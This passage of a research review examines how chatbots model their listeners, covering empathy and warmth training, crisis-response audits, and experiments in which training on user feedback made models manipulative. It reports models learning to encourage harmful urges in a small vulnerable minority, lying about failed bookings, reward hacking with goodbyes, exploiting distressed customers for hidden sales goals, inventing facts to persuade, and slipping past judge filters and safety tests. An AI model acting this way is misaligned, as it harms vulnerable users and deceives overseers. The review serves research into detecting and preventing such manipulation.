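| Reinforcement learning | 7.38 | 7.39 | not tested | not tested |

Prompting helped modestly. Perspective Taking produced statistically significant gains in all four columns, the largest being 0.21 points. Foresee and Reflect produced significant gains for GPT-4o but not for Llama. GPT-4o improved most in listening and empathy, where Perspective Taking raised its MentalChat16K scores by 0.49 and 0.39.

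Fine-tuning lowered Llama's ethics scores on both datasets. On MentalChat16K, the score fell from 5.85 to 5.58 with supervised fine-tuning and to 5.50 with reinforcement learning. On ESC, it fell from 5.92 to 5.77 and 5.52, respectively. The effect on safety was less consistent. Both methods reduced Llama's safety score on ESC from 8.09 to about 8, but supervised fine-tuning raised it on MentalChat16K from 7.99 to 8.15. GPT-4o's ethics scores rose on both datasets after supervised fine-tuning, so training on story questions doesn't always lower them. One possibility is that small models more easily lose some of their earlier safety training when developers fine-tune them on a narrow task.

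Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people and randomly assigned each to the GPT-4o versions or the Llama versions. Participants picked a topic that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and had a three-round conversation. In each round they ranked unlabelled replies from the different versions, and the conversation continued from the reply they ranked first.

Participants showed no reliable preference (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and p = 0.94 for Llama). With four versions of GPT-4o, random ranking would give each an average rank of 2.5, and the actual averages ranged from 2.43 to 2.56. The prompted versions ranked slightly ahead of the unmodified one in both model families. With only about 50 people per family, the study could have missed a small preference, but it would probably have detected a large one.

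This is a fair test of whether current methods for improving theory of mind make conversations noticeably better, and they don't seem to. It provides less evidence about training on listeners' reactions, which none of the four methods involved. It is also a weak test of whether changed wording reduces harm, because participants ranked replies by preference, and someone worried about an exam may never see the sentence that would have made a difference to someone in danger. The automatic scores for safety and ethics come closer to measuring harm, but fine-tuning sometimes lowers them.

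### The cost of sounding warm

Changing how a model sounds can also change the content of its answers, so trying new wording carries a risk. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer responses and compared each with its original version. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the loss of accuracy was especially large when users expressed vulnerability. The warm versions were also significantly more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

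Each warm model in this experiment had a nearly identical counterpart without the warmth training, so the extra errors must have come from that training. The result is evidence against assuming that a listener model will adjust tone and leave content alone. With the frightened user, a warmer model might shift from "most are harmless, a few aren't" to "I'm sure you'll be fine".

Warmth training differs from listener modelling because it pushes the model towards one style for everybody, whereas a listener model could predict that a particular user will find a warm reply evasive. The two become similar if the developer uses the listener model only to make users feel better.

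### What deployed systems can tell us

Chatbots already have these conversations on a large scale. Ajmani and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by OpenAI that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that would be 1.2 million people, and a failure that affected 1% of them would reach 12,000.

In May 2026, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds when signs of danger build up gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect a request with earlier warning signs that can make an ordinary-looking question worrying. When the signs appear in separate conversations, a specially trained model writes *safety summaries*, short factual notes that OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to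 a serious safety concern.

OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations that it had designed to resemble high-risk situations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement in safe responses | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users in ordinary conversations had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them.

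The percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean going from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. Companies can use tests like these to compare two versions of a product on the same cases, which outsiders often can't do, but the tests can't show how often the product fails in ordinary use or what happens to the people who use it.

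The update detects a user's risk but doesn't predict how she will take a reply. Its summaries of earlier conversations could still supply context that a listener model needs, since a speaker who has forgotten last week's conversation has lost part of the common ground. But OpenAI limits the summaries to acute dangers, so they wouldn't record that the frightened user's mother had died of cancer. An inaccurate summary could also make matters worse, because the user can't easily correct a false assumption she doesn't know the chatbot is making.

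Logs of real conversations are less artificial than company tests. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. A language model flagged 800 conversations for possible suicide or self-harm risk, of which Ash's separate safety classifier had already flagged 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of these, and the other three involved self-harm without confirmed suicide risk.

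Clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations to check for cases that the flagging had missed. They found six with a real risk, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that missed cases make up at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But nearly all conversations involve no such risk, so this figure is a poor measure of how often Ash misses people who need the resources. Among those people, six successes out of six is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

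The audit measured whether Ash delivered crisis resources, not how users received them. In one of the three conversations that counted as failures, the user left feedback saying that talking to Ash had made the urge to self-harm go away. The frustrated respondent's conversation in Ajmani and colleagues' survey would have counted as a success, because the chatbot kept recommending a helpline. Logs show what a chatbot said, how often it said it and what users typed next. Researchers have to follow up with users to learn how they took the words and what they did afterwards.

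Case reports and lawsuits sometimes cover what happened afterwards. Ajmani and colleagues note a small number of public cases, some known through legal action, in which teenagers in crisis turned to chatbots whose failures may have contributed to serious harm or death. Aquilina and colleagues' sources include court filings in cases against OpenAI and Character Technologies, which the researchers mark as allegations that no court has ruled on. Researchers can learn from such cases about kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but not how common those failures are. In a single case, it is also very hard to know whether different wording would have changed the outcome. Disasters are more likely than other outcomes to reach the news or the courts, and a company's own reports may favour successes.

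### The people who are hardest to predict

A listener model might be least accurate for the people who most need it. Suppose 980 out of 1,000 users react in ordinary ways, and the model predicts 95% of their reactions correctly. The other 20 are at serious risk, and the model predicts only half of their reactions correctly. Its overall accuracy would still be 94.1%, so a developer who looked only at the average would see little wrong.

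There are several reasons to expect this pattern. Language models' guesses about how people interpret a clue vary less than people's own guesses, and simulated users are worse substitutes for speakers of some dialects. Some people at risk also hide what they mean. One Ash user described a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things like self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier didn't trigger.

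Specialised training won't necessarily solve the problem. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, compared six general models with six adapted for mental health or medicine. The mental health models were consistently worse at identifying crises and judging their severity. Xiong and colleagues also gave models the same problem from people of different races, genders, ages, religions and incomes. The quality of GPT-5.1's emotional support varied by at most 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but PsycoLLM's varied by 0.29. That gap isn't huge, but it is an average and could hide larger errors in individual conversations.

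Messy writing had a bigger effect. When Xiong and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to users' messages, the overall score for Claude Sonnet 4.5's support fell from 4.59 to 1.92. The noise was artificial, and newer models may perform better. But messages typed in a panic are unlikely to be as clean as those in a tidy test set.

A chatbot can ask instead of guessing, but at present chatbots rarely ask the question that would help most. In Nepal and colleagues' experiment, 8,818 replies urged the user to seek outside help after she had refused it, and only 173 of them, or 2%, asked what was stopping her. The right wording often depends on the answer. A user who fears being a burden might need to hear that helpline staff have chosen to do this work. One who can't speak aloud without her family hearing might need a text service, and one who had a bad experience with a helpline might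 need a different kind of help.

The experts Ajmani and colleagues interviewed suggested similar questions, such as whether the user has somewhere to go or someone to see tomorrow. These questions still point towards human help but sound less like an attempt to end the conversation. The chatbot could also ask the user directly, "What did you take that to mean?" If the frightened user answers "that it's probably cancer", the chatbot no longer needs to predict what she thinks.

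Asking has limits, however. Someone who went to a chatbot because she feared judgement may not tell it the truth, and a person with a delusion may sincerely give answers based on it. In an emergency, questions mustn't delay help.

The question also has to be worded before the chatbot knows much about the user. "Are you thinking about suicide?" could come across as concern or as the first question on a form. For the opening reply, a developer may therefore do better with wording that clinicians have written and tested on many kinds of people, and use individual predictions only once the user's answers have given the model some information about them. Nobody knows yet how well this would work, and Nepal and colleagues point out that it remains untested which ways of continuing the conversation best help people to seek help.

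## Experiments in which rewarding the user's reaction produces manipulation

Several research groups have trained chatbots on users' reactions, simulated or real, and some of those chatbots learned to manipulate people.

### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, compare definitions built from four ingredients:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person in this way raises the system's reward in training.
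- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it had planned how the influence would serve its objective.
- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change what she believes, wants or does.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than she would have been otherwise.

None of these criteria identifies manipulation well on its own. A system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, though *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring it from the designers' aims or from effects they could have foreseen. Manipulation isn't always harmful. Requiring people to opt out of organ donation, rather than opt in, exploits their inertia but may do a lot of good.

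Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as a difficult case, because the target may see exactly what is happening and still give in.

Grice's account of meaning can be used to define covertness more precisely. If open communication works by letting the listener recognise the speaker's intention, it should pass a disclosure test, meaning that the words would still work if the listener knew why the speaker had chosen them. Guilt trips may pass this test, so a definition of manipulation also has to cover influence that openly exploits a weakness.

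Suppose a chatbot predicts that the frightened user will panic, so it writes, "Most spots like this are harmless, a few aren't, and the scan is how you find out." If its developer rewards it for keeping users calm, the reply has three of the four ingredients of manipulation: the chatbot has an incentive, it planned the wording around her reaction, and she doesn't know that. A definition that left out the fourth, harm, would therefore count ordinary tact as manipulation. But the reply passes the disclosure test, because she would have no reason to trust the odds less if the chatbot added, "I put the good news first because you sounded frightened." "It's nothing to worry about" fails, because it would stop working if she knew that the chatbot had chosen it to get a better rating.

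*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable rule for judging whether a reply exploits a customer's weakness. A reply is exploitative if at least one sentence uses the situation a customer has disclosed as a reason or as pressure to take an option, decide immediately or stop asking others. The rule covers "You're too anxious to wait, so book our private scan today", even though the sales pitch is obvious, but it doesn't cover sympathy alone.

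### Learning to target 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. The researchers used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model held many conversations, and a second language model rated its replies as the user might. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

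| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a harmful urge, such as drinking or violence | Encourage the urge |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Has a strong opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

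The model behaved well at first, except in some advice conversations, but learned these behaviours within a few rounds. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

In the first therapy experiment, every user rewarded encouragement. Many real people would rather hear a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixture of users. The model saw a short profile of each one, such as a 49-year-old manager who was struggling to quit smoking and tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. Users like him gave good ratings when the model encouraged their urges, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the profiles didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

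A made-up example shows why targeting vulnerable users earns the most reward. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and that encouragement earns 1 point from them and 0 from anyone else, while sound advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns 0.98 points on average, encouraging everyone earns 0.02, and encouraging only the vulnerable users while giving the rest sound advice earns 1. A developer watching the average rating would see it rise from 0.98 to 1 and might think the model had improved.

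To target users, the chatbot needs a model of the listener, because it has to predict which ones will welcome encouragement. It learned to make these predictions without separate training, because they raised its reward.

Reading a model's reasoning might not reveal the manipulation. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write private reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Training had not included such reasoning, so these justifications seem to have developed along with the behaviour. A developer who inspected this model's explicit predictions about users could find what looked like concern for them.

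All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give such ratings. That assumption seems safe for flattery, but less safe for encouragement to commit violence.

### Safety training and judge models

One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. The tests were poor at detecting the problem even without the added safety examples. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

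In the second, GPT-4o-mini acted as a judge and removed harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried giving the judge a simple question, a set of written principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth version, they used the conversations the judge flagged as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about tickets, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Such a question is hard for a judge to fault because a helpful travel agent might ask it too. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

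### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward and reported a more empathetic chatbot. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays a user with a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 works out how the reply made the user feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The chatbot's instructions are to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

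Training raised the score of the best version of Qwen2.5-7B from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test with the same kind of simulated user, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time. The share of failed conversations fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's mathematics scores hardly changed. This version reasoned about its reply before writing it, and the same training method without that step reached only 61.7, so thinking about the listener made the model better at pleasing the simulated user.

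The trained models gave more praise and showed more of what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy, but they still rarely gave advice. This category includes agreeing with the user through self-disclosure and telling the supporter's own story. A chatbot has no life story, so any it tells about itself is made up, and the user would probably find it less comforting if she knew that.

Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable because the simulator derives it through explicit reasoning steps. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue inherently non-verifiable because it has no single right answer. Both descriptions can be true because researchers can check how the simulator reached a score of 90, but not whether a reply that scores 90 was good for the user.

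*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of this training that the emotion score had missed. In RLVER's training pool, 24.6% of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in the same environment, varying this share from 0 to 50%. They tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it said that the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

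The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers left this at 34–36%, but each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. The models also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault and distinguished the two groups as well as before, so they had lowered their standard for everybody.

Asking for honesty barely helped. Among models trained with at least 24.6% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 13 points when the posters made no request and by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong.

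When users' goals weren't stated, training made the model more agreeable with everyone. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model instead learned to tell users what they wanted to hear. It endorsed at least 96% of the posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than the original model had. This looks like the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

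Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other groups had trained for empathy and released. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, one of RLVER's own models endorsed them three to six percentage points more often than its original version did. Five of the six usable models showed such a rise, although a prediction the researchers had registered for two of them held for only one. The released models differ from their originals in many ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of the cause. RLVER's success evidently doesn't contradict the findings on manipulation, because its emotion score didn't measure whether the comforting replies were right.

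### Training on real users' hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reactions from real people. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

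| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. But the effect on people was real, and it was largest in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

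The version with the most weight on hearts overused sign-offs like "bye, sending love!" and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model had learned to end conversations rather than to make them pleasant. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such habits to reducing complex preferences to a single number, which easily measured features can dominate.

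Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. This could matter more in sensitive conversations than the affectionate goodbyes, which are mostly just silly. The frightened user might get a warm farewell instead of a question about what worries her. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing accurate from inaccurate replies.

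### Why similar rewards had different results

The model trained on hearts was also rewarded for helpfulness and safety, which had a combined weight of 1, compared with at most 0.3 for hearts. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the user's rating was the whole reward. The users also wanted different things. Most simulated users in RLVER wanted something other than validation, and Meta's users mainly seem to have rewarded cheerfulness, whereas the vulnerable users in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement to harm themselves or others.

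Some of the difference comes from what the researchers looked for. Harmful advice to a small group would barely change an average over a million prompts, as the arithmetic of the therapy setting shows. Meta's result therefore shows that training on hearts didn't visibly corrupt most conversations, but it is weak evidence that no users were worse off. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising models for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI has had to roll back overly flattering updates, so companies sometimes miss such problems before release.

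A company that deploys a chatbot can also give it a harmful incentive without training it. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models 540 everyday decisions with two options each. They recorded which option a model preferred, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. For example, a model that had always recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher was told to promote the voucher. When the customer said money was extremely tight, the model cited this as a reason to take the voucher.

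Fourteen of the models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. Among the nine open models, the rate of exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers disclosed financial strain than when they said money was no issue, and 6.7 points higher when they were distressed than when they were calm. Customers who said they knew little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge.

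The open models pushed the goal in 54% of replies when the prompt simply stated it. This rose to 69% when the prompt also offered points for success and told the model to reason about what the customer believed, wanted and feared. These two changes came together, so the rise can't be attributed to listener modelling alone. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, so the behaviour is avoidable. But *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that models' rankings on manipulation don't carry over between tasks, so its low rate in customer service may not extend to other settings.

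### Asking for feedback after the consequences

When the frightened user rates a reply immediately, she is partly rating the future she expects. "It's nothing to worry about" makes that future look bright, so it earns a good rating whether or not the spot is harmless. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to remove this incentive by collecting feedback after the consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes cruel, so they simulate them:

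1. The chatbot advises a user, who then makes a decision.
2. A *world model*, which is a language model that predicts events, simulates what happens next.
3. An evaluator sees the outcome and only then judges the conversation.
4. Training favours the conversations that the evaluator preferred.

In a simulated shop, for instance, a chatbot can persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but it can't make the television show an 8K picture. The customer finds out before giving feedback, so the lie isn't rewarded. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the world model makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

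They also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total benefit to the user from two conversations and their consequences, and let N be the number of future steps that the evaluator sees. The probability that the evaluator prefers the first conversation lies between

σ(β × (R₁ − R₂ − ε)) and σ(β × (R₁ − R₂ + ε)), where ε = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

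As before, σ turns a number into a probability. β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better outcome, γ is the number that a benefit's weight is multiplied by for each step into the future, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one step. If γ is 0.9 and benefits run from 0 to 1, the margin ε is 9 when the evaluator sees no future steps, 3.1 with ten steps and 0.05 with 50. With enough hindsight, the feedback gets as close as you like to that of someone who could see the entire future.

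The proof assumes that benefits are bounded, that later ones count for less, and that the evaluator is more likely to prefer an outcome the better it is. It covers the error from stopping the simulation too early, but not errors in the simulation itself. It also treats the user's preferences as fixed. A chatbot that made a lonely user dependent on it, and happy about it, could still get excellent feedback in hindsight.

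The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In the shopping task, the customer's benefit was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacked a feature they needed, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on whether a cheaper one would also have been suitable. Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

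| Training method | Feedback | Customer's rating | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Preference optimisation | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, although they gave nearly perfect ratings. Reinforcement learning with hindsight still achieved a benefit of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, although its simulations were less accurate.

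Liang and colleagues then tested versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who shopped for an item with a required feature.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked both chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that satisfaction at the end of a conversation can be a poor measure of how good the advice was. But the study was artificial. Participants chose from a short menu of questions, the replies had been written in advance, and nobody had to keep an unsuitable television.

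Feedback given in hindsight also misses information that the outcome doesn't reveal. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 model had them, but a $770 model did too. The customer learned that the purchase met the requirement but never saw the cheaper option, so the evaluator had no reason to object.

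Rare disasters would be a bigger problem in medicine. Suppose 95% of spots like the frightened user's are harmless, and "nothing to worry about" leads her to skip the scan. In 95 out of 100 simulated futures, she stays healthy, avoids a week of worry and may prefer the soothing reply. If training records only which reply the evaluator preferred, the soothing reply could win 95% of the comparisons, and each missed cancer would count as only one loss. A developer would need evaluators who see many possible futures together, or a score that reflects how bad each outcome is.

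### Other remedies

Developers can also reward something other than a reaction. LACIE rewards accurate beliefs about an answer, and another method penalizes misleading a house buyer. Researchers tested the first with a few human listeners and the second only with simulated buyers. A simpler option is to give users' reactions less weight. Meta's middle version did this and showed no obvious reward hacking, but it still said "bye" more often. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply is also very helpful, but they left this for later work.

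Zhang and colleagues indirectly tested the effect of limiting what the model can see about each user. Hiding users' goals largely prevented targeting, but the model became too agreeable with everyone instead. Leaving validation-seekers out of the training pool worked better, since the model then stayed close to its original behaviour. This would be difficult with real people, because even in simulation a user's opening message was a poor guide to what they wanted.

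Carroll and colleagues describe a subtler approach from research on recommender systems, which is to train the system as if its outputs couldn't affect certain parts of the user's state. A chatbot trained this way might predict that a reply will soothe the frightened user but get no reward for soothing her. The researchers knew of no language model research that had applied the causal analysis this would require. They also suggest asking people what influence they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. A chatbot could ask the frightened user whether she wants to hear the odds even if they might upset her. But the Reddit posters who asked for honesty benefited little, which suggests that such requests have to affect the reward in training, not just appear in the prompt.

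A chatbot could also tell users what it has inferred about them, for example "you seem frightened, so I'm starting with the odds". This would make the influence less covert and let users correct mistakes. It would in effect run the disclosure test in every conversation, and a company would find it awkward to display "this user is easily persuaded". None of the experiments described here tried it.

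Outsiders can look for manipulation in the conversations. Jiang and colleagues trained small detectors that identified exploitative sales pitches with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, while language models without special training averaged at most 62%. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training. When the company had told the chatbot to hide its goal, the detectors also struggled to distinguish pitches the company had ordered from ones the chatbot had made on its own, although training on more varied instructions helped considerably.

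## Persuasion experiments with and without knowledge of the target

A chatbot that pressures a worried customer into taking a voucher has a goal, a fluent style and some idea of what the customer fears, and any of these might explain its success. To test whether a better model of the listener makes a system more persuasive, or whether fluent arguments are enough, researchers have to keep the persuader and its goal the same and change only what it knows about the person it is trying to persuade (the target).

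*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studies persuasion using a game in which the persuader chooses which facts to reveal.

### A game in which saying everything loses

The persuader and the target chat about three proposals, for instance on AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target is missing four. The persuader wins if the target chooses the proposal the persuader wants.

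In one game, the persuader wants proposal A. The target likes safety, speed and trust, and starts out preferring C. It doesn't know that A would speed up development, that C would weaken safety, or that B would both speed up development and raise public trust. Suppose the target adds a point for each effect it likes and subtracts one for each it dislikes. With made-up values for the five facts it already knows, its scores might be:

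| What the target has learned | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A speeds up development, and C weakens safety | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The persuader therefore has to reveal the facts about A and C and withhold those about B. Every game has this structure, but the values and the missing facts vary, so no single message wins every game. When the persuader wins, the target has picked something it would have rejected if it had known everything, even though the persuader may have said nothing false. The phrase "worth checking" could mislead the calm user in the same way.

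Random talk rarely works. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that would spoil the plan. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts turn up among the other seven. The product is highest, at 7.5%, with six facts.

In *revealed* games, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In *hidden* games, it has to ask or work it out.

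### Three kinds of target

In the first experiment, the target was a program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It answers questions truthfully but offers no other information, and only relevant facts can change its choice. In the second, the targets were people who were assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well by them. In the third, the targets were people who acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The persuader was either a person or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025.

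| Target | Persuader | Won when hidden | Won when revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People playing a role | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did much better than people when it was shown the bot's preferences, but no better than chance when it had to find them out. When the preferences were hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 against 6.1 per game) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5).

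In one transcript, o3 opened by praising a proposal because it would speed up progress and raise public trust, but didn't ask whether the bot valued those things until its fourth message. The bot disliked both. o3 then claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was about three times as large as its other effects, although the game gave no sizes for the effects, and this didn't persuade the bot.

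People were easier to persuade. o3 asked people role-playing the target only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still won about half the time. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in the revealed games but not in the hidden ones (p = 0.10).

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts that came up in each of these conversations. In hidden games, o3's win rate would have dropped from 51% to 2%, and human persuaders' from 34% to 2%. So almost none of their success came from selecting the right facts.

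### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

Gullibility doesn't fit the role-play results as an explanation, because the target almost never chose worse than the bot would have. The target made the same choice as the bot in 61% of those games, a different but equally good choice in 20%, and a better one in 19%. Part of the difference comes from ties. When two proposals were equally good for the bot, it kept the one it had preferred first, while a person could let the persuader have their way without ending up worse off.

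People also volunteered information, for example by asking which option would do most for the environment, so persuaders didn't need to ask for it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if persuaders had used that information to pick the right facts, they would have convinced the bot too.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have persuaded people through the sheer volume of what it said, but their own checks give this little support. The number of different facts revealed had no clear relationship with success, and in the role-play games longer messages were associated with *less* success after adjusting for who was persuading. But the count covers only the game's nine facts, so it misses everything o3 made up. In one conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a target that its preferred proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20% and pay towns a 2% royalty on power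 sales. The game specified only whether each proposal would help, harm or not affect the ecosystem and the local economy.

In the experiments with people, Moore and colleagues also dropped games in which the target's first choice, made before any conversation, didn't match the target's values. That left 184 of 413 role-play games and 146 of 422 games with real values. The 94% figure is 17 wins out of 18. When the researchers put the dropped games back, o3's improvement from hidden to revealed games in the third experiment was no longer significant, but its lead over people in revealed games was significant.

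### Two readings

A developer can't make a chatbot safe by leaving out a model of the listener. o3 persuaded people at a fair rate while showing no sign of planning around what they knew or wanted. A chatbot selling private scans could frighten many users with a standard speech about late diagnosis.

But where rhetoric couldn't work, information about the target raised o3's success from 6% to 65%. The model was evidently good at working out which facts would move a target whose beliefs it knew. Its main difficulty was finding out those beliefs, so a listener model that supplied them could make some kinds of persuasion much more effective. Sometimes the user supplies such information herself. If the frightened user begins by saying that her mother died of cancer, the chatbot is already playing something close to a revealed game.

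The two readings are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the listener. Rhetoric is enough to persuade people who go along with a confident speaker, but knowledge of the target should matter more with people who check each claim against what they want. Moore and colleagues expect careful targets to respond better to tailored arguments, but they haven't tested this.

The researchers suspect that o3 failed because it lacked a causal understanding of minds, but they acknowledge that it may just have been poor at planning over several steps, keeping track of what it had learned, or dealing with such a curt partner. They tested no later model, so the 6% figure doesn't establish a limit for current models.

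### Changing beliefs without talking

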